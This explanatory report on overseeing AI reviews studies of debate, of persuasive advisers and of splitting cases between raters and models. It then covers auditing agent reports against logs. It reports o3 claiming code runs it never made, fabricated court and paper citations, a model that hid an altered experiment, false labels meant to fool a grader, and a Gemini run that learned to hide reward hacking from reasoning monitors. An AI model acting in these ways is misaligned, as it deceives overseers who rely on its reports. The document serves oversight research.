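Most answers that raters judge can't be checked by having a program search a short text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, judge claims about COVID-19. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

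The adviser had large effects in both directions, which the average doesn't show. When the study's published subgroups are combined, people ended up correct 84% of the time if the adviser defended the correct answer and 37% if it didn't. These figures are close to the 87% and 35% that Si and colleagues found for right and wrong explanations. Among judges who started with the right answer and had an adviser that argued against it, half switched to the wrong one.

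In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate for three turns, with no private text for either debater. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, and the researchers recruited judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, whereas it went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

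The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points lower. The percentages mean that 53 of 92 people were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after hearing an adviser, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Even the debate group's result is not clearly better than guessing. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs without making people reliable judges.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two models work through their disagreement together instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

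Arguments can also make an easy question harder. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer, none of which contained new evidence. For example, one question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the argument against "bedroom" was that many people share one.

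The table gives average ratings for the two sets of questions, one about social situations and one about general knowledge.

| What people saw | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | General: right answer | General: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against it | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
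| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Even an argument in favour of a right answer lowered its rating, perhaps because people wondered why something obvious needed defending. With both arguments, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank by 45% for social questions and 25% for general ones. People still rated the right answers higher on average, so many might still have chosen correctly. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

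The same arguments moved the ratings of 17 language models in mostly the same directions as those of human raters, except that arguments in favour raised the models' ratings of right answers. A project therefore can't assume that a model judge will be unaffected by arguments that sway its human raters.

### When raters skip the check

Fok and Weld's condition explains most of these results if it means that help must make claims easier to check, rather than easier to decide on. ChatGPT's explanations cut the time people took by more than half because they let people decide without checking. Wikipedia paragraphs took longer to read, but they gave people something to check a claim against. Carro and colleagues' debates are a partial exception, since people improved without any verified evidence. Judges can notice when one side leaves an objection unanswered, but their final accuracy suggests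 that this is a weak check.

An easy check also has no value if raters don't do it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of questions, covering facts, reasoning, bias, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. One form of AI help listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, without marking the model's preferred answer. Another split the question into smaller ones. The model answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

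| Human accuracy on questions that the model got wrong | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The smaller questions raised raters' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but raters with help repeated more of the model's mistakes. On a test of detecting lies, when the model's first choice was wrong but the right answer was on the list, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. On a test of cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, and raters mostly read over its answers, even though these questions should have been easier to check.

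Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the difference. The helpers also had no web search, so they gave raters reasons but no sources. The researchers suggest requiring raters to record their own verdict before they see any help, but did not test this.

### Dividing the cases

If people and models make different mistakes, a project can improve accuracy by sending each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Jain and colleagues chose between them using the checking model's confidence. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. They kept the model's verdict when that share was above 62% and otherwise used the majority verdict of several raters. This rule sent 280 of 1,918 sentences to raters.

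| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People | 80.6% |
| The model | 87.7% |
| The model when confident, otherwise unaided people | 89.3% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people with evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the 280 uncertain sentences (71.3% against 60.5%). The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain is probably slightly too large. Some raters who saw evidence had also had earlier practice. In the later round, the combination reached 90.3% without evidence, so practice may explain about half of the last step in the table.

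Most of the remaining errors are in sentences that people never see. The published figures imply that the model was right on 92% of the sentences it was confident about. It got about 125 of those wrong, compared with about 43 errors among the sentences that people judged with evidence. Using the model's confidence to divide sentences between it and people is therefore a poor way to catch an invented date that the model confidently accepts.

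Shi and colleagues found the method hard to apply more widely. On 12.7% of their questions, unaided people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. They tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The confidence signals were too weak, with AUCs for separating right from wrong answers of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement among human raters.

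A project should therefore test any rule for dividing cases between raters and the model on its own material before relying on it. It can use planted answers with known verdicts, choosing a confidence threshold on half of them and measuring accuracy on the other half. If people are no more accurate than the model below the threshold, sending them those cases only adds cost. The project should also send people a random sample of the confident cases. In Jain and colleagues' data, a 5% sample would contain about 82 sentences and six errors, too few to estimate the error rate precisely but enough to reveal a serious failure. The project should repeat the test whenever the model changes or the raters gain experience.

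A rater and a model can also split the work on a single answer. The model could search for passages about who paid for the library, and the rater could then decide whether they support the claim about the mill owner, without seeing the model's verdict.

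## Overseeing reports of work the overseer did not see

When a model works as an agent, its final answer is often a report of what it did, such as "I read the file" or "I ran the tests and they passed". The evidence for such a claim is usually a log of the commands the model ran and their output. If the log is complete and has no entry for the tests, the claim to have run them is fabricated, even if every test would have passed.

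Raters who did not see the work can easily reward a fabricated report by mistake. Suppose one agent never runs the tests but writes "I fixed the bug and all 212 tests pass", while another writes "I fixed the bug but couldn't run the tests". To a rater without the logs, the first looks like better work. The invented test run also makes the rest of the report more believable, because a rater who thinks the tests passed has less reason to inspect the code.

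### Actions the model could not have taken

In April 2025 the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often told users that it had run some. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and to have copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a large number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

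Transluce described these inventions as frequent, but its human testers and an automated questioner were looking for them and pressed the model about its claims. The study therefore doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

The researchers proposed several causes, all of them hypotheses because outsiders couldn't vary how OpenAI trained the model. Pretraining leaves models with some tendency to invent, and training on human ratings may encourage them to go along with a user who assumes they can run code. Other causes are more specific to reasoning models. Rewarding correct final answers gives no credit for admitting that a step was impossible, and a model trained with a code tool may keep describing its use after the tool is gone. The model also wrote private reasoning before each reply, but the software discarded it before the next turn, so when a user asked how the model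 had reached its last answer, it no longer had access to that reasoning.

If the last explanation is right, asking an agent "Did you really run that?" is a poor check, because the reply is another report and the model may have no record to base it on.

### Invented citations in court

Legal filings show that experts can miss inventions even when they have access to the record. A citation in a brief implies that someone found a court decision and read it. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of rulings on filings with AI-invented material had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material (*AI Hallucination Cases*), so the total leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. *100 UK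 AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK.

Charlotin's quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and the fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a little over halfway through. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The counts alone don't establish whether filings contain fewer invented citations or courts are noticing fewer of them.

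Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), but lawyers make the same mistake. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published an analysis of 114 US cases in which lawyers' filings contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Opposing lawyers, the court itself or both had found the errors.

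Opposing lawyers often have the best reason to check citations. In a trademark case described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, they found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. Courts have begun to award them money for the time this takes. An Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

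Even opposing lawyers and judges can miss fabricated citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that the opposing lawyers in *Noland v. Land of the Free* learned of the fabricated citations only after the court had ordered an explanation. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* reports that a Georgia trial court adopted bogus citations from a lawyer's proposed order in a divorce case.

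Asking for the cited decision helps only if the copy comes from an independent source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers filed what they presented as copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more bogus citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the fake decisions instead of correcting the record.

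### Invented references in research papers

Peer reviewers have less to gain from checking citations than an opposing lawyer does. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million preprints and journal papers, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Conferences have the same problem. In January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers had read and approved these papers before a systematic search for the cited works exposed the inventions.

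Yin found that the invented references were spread thinly across many papers, which makes them hard to catch with a spot check. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented and a reviewer looks up three at random, the chance of finding it is 7.5%. The invented references also disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent, and reviewers may be less likely to check a reference with a familiar name.

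### Comparing the report with the log

An overseer can check an agent's report against its log much as a lawyer checks a brief against court records. The procedure has five steps:

1. Software that the agent can't alter records every command, when it ran and its full output.
2. A person or a second model splits the agent's report into separate actions and results.
3. A program looks for the log entry behind each one, and a person judges any match that needs interpretation.
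4. The software copies the relevant output straight from the log, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.
5. The overseer then works in the other direction, looking through the log for important actions that the report leaves out.

As an invented example, suppose an agent has to correct how a library's catalogue software reads dates.

| What the agent reported | What the log contains | Verdict |
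|---|---|---|
| "I read the import file" | It opened 200 of the file's 900 lines | Partly supported |
| "I corrected the date format" | An edit to the line that reads dates | Supported |
| "I ran all 212 tests" | One command, which ran 12 tests | Contradicted |
| "They all passed" | "12 passed" | Supported for 12 tests only |
| "I compared the result with the old records" | No entry | Unsupported |
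| Nothing | It deleted a test that had failed | Omitted |

The fourth step would show the overseer "12 passed" instead of "all 212". It also avoids the problem in *Mata*, because the output comes from the log rather than the model that wrote the report.

Checking only the agent's claims would miss the deleted test. Such omissions can be serious. In a 2026 test described by Anthropic, a model altered an experiment, let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly.

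Some claims remain hard to check. An agent may say "I considered two other designs" truthfully without having run any command that would appear in the log, so the lack of a record proves little. A list of actions also can't show that "the software now reads every date correctly", so the overseer needs further tests to judge that claim. Gaps in the log can make an honest agent look dishonest, so before relying on a log, a project should carry out a few known actions with each tool and confirm that the log records them all.

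### How many reports to audit

A program that matches claims with log entries will miss some made-up claims, so people should also audit a sample of reports in full by reading the whole log, opening the files and rerunning the tests. Software should pick the reports at random after the agent has finished. This audit measures how often the agent makes up claims, which can't be learned from how often an overseer notices planted ones.

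The chance of finding at least one invention is:

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ

Here f is the share of reports that contain an invention, s is the chance that auditing such a report exposes it, and n is the number of audits. If 5% of reports contain an invention and audits always expose it, the chance that 59 audits find no inventions is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the overseer has a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 58 audits, that chance is just under 95%.

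| Reports with an invention | Audits needed if they always find it | Audits needed if they find it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A clean result limits how common inventions are likely to be but doesn't rule them out. If 59 audits that never miss an invention find none, the overseer can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of reports contain one. That still allows for about 500 in 10,000 reports. Measuring the rate takes more work than detecting the problem, since estimating a rate of 5% to within two percentage points would require roughly 460 audits.

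Suppose each of the 59 reports makes ten claims and an affected report contains one invention. Checking one random claim per report, instead of all ten, finds the invention in an affected report only 10% of the time, so the chance of catching anything in the 59 reports drops to about 26%. Auditing six whole reports requires checking about as many claims and gives almost the same chance, but it can also reveal omissions, such as the deleted test.

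Checking a random sample of reports suits routine work, where one missed fabrication does limited harm. If a false report could let an agent delete medical records or release unsafe software, the overseer should check every report before acting on it.

### Rewarding the admission separately

Audits cover only some reports, but an agent could disclose its shortcuts in all of them. Ordinary rewards can discourage disclosure for the same reason they can encourage inventing a date. If audits seldom catch hidden shortcuts, an agent can get a higher average reward by hiding one than by admitting it. A rater who strongly prefers "all tests pass" to "I couldn't run the tests" further lowers the reward for admitting it.

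OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this penalty. After answering, the model gets a separate request for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model doesn't lose reward by admitting a shortcut.

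In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the first three sentences as 12, 18 and 12 words long, but they had 11, 19 and 20. OpenAI treats the labels as an attempt to trick the grader. In its confession, the model wrote that it hadn't met the requirement. The false labels resemble an invented test result because they report a check that the answer itself contradicts.

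OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 9% of the violations. If it broke them in only a fifth, it would have failed to confess 22%. An overseer needs to know the share of violations that go unconfessed to judge how much to trust a confession that reports no problems.

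In another experiment, OpenAI scored both the answers and the confessions with a weaker judge model that was easy to fool. This judge rated the answers as increasingly accurate, while a stronger judge rated them as less and less accurate. But the confessions improved, and by the end the answering model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a false account that will satisfy the judge.

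OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept because it used relatively little computing power and data. Confessions also reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. Most of the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. A model may therefore fail to confess an invented date if it treats the date as fact. Confessions seem more likely to expose invented actions, as long as the record of what the model did is still available to it when it writes the confession. Overseers should also check confessions against the log, because confessions are also the model's own reports.

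### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

An accident at Google illustrates the danger of penalizing openness. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read this text for signs of "reward hacking", or taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Cheng quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

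The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. An overseer who searched only the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

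The two shares don't show the total number of shortcuts. If shortcuts increased by the same 26% as suspicious features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, the penalty failed to reduce shortcuts and led the model to leave many more of them out of its reasoning.

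Google compared this with a similar run done after it had removed the reasoning from view. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. But the affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Reasoning written during a task also differs from a report written afterwards.

Still, the result fits the incentive, since punishing a model for what it admits can teach it to stop admitting the act while it keeps doing it. The same could happen without an accident if a developer trains a model on users' ratings of agent reports and users give lower ratings to reports that disclose a skipped step.

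A safer approach is to base penalties on the log. If the log shows that an agent skipped the tests, the agent should lose the same points whether or not it admitted this. The developer should also not use confessions to choose which logs to inspect for penalties, because confessing would then make an agent more likely to lose points. An overseer can still act on a confession by running the missing tests before accepting the work.
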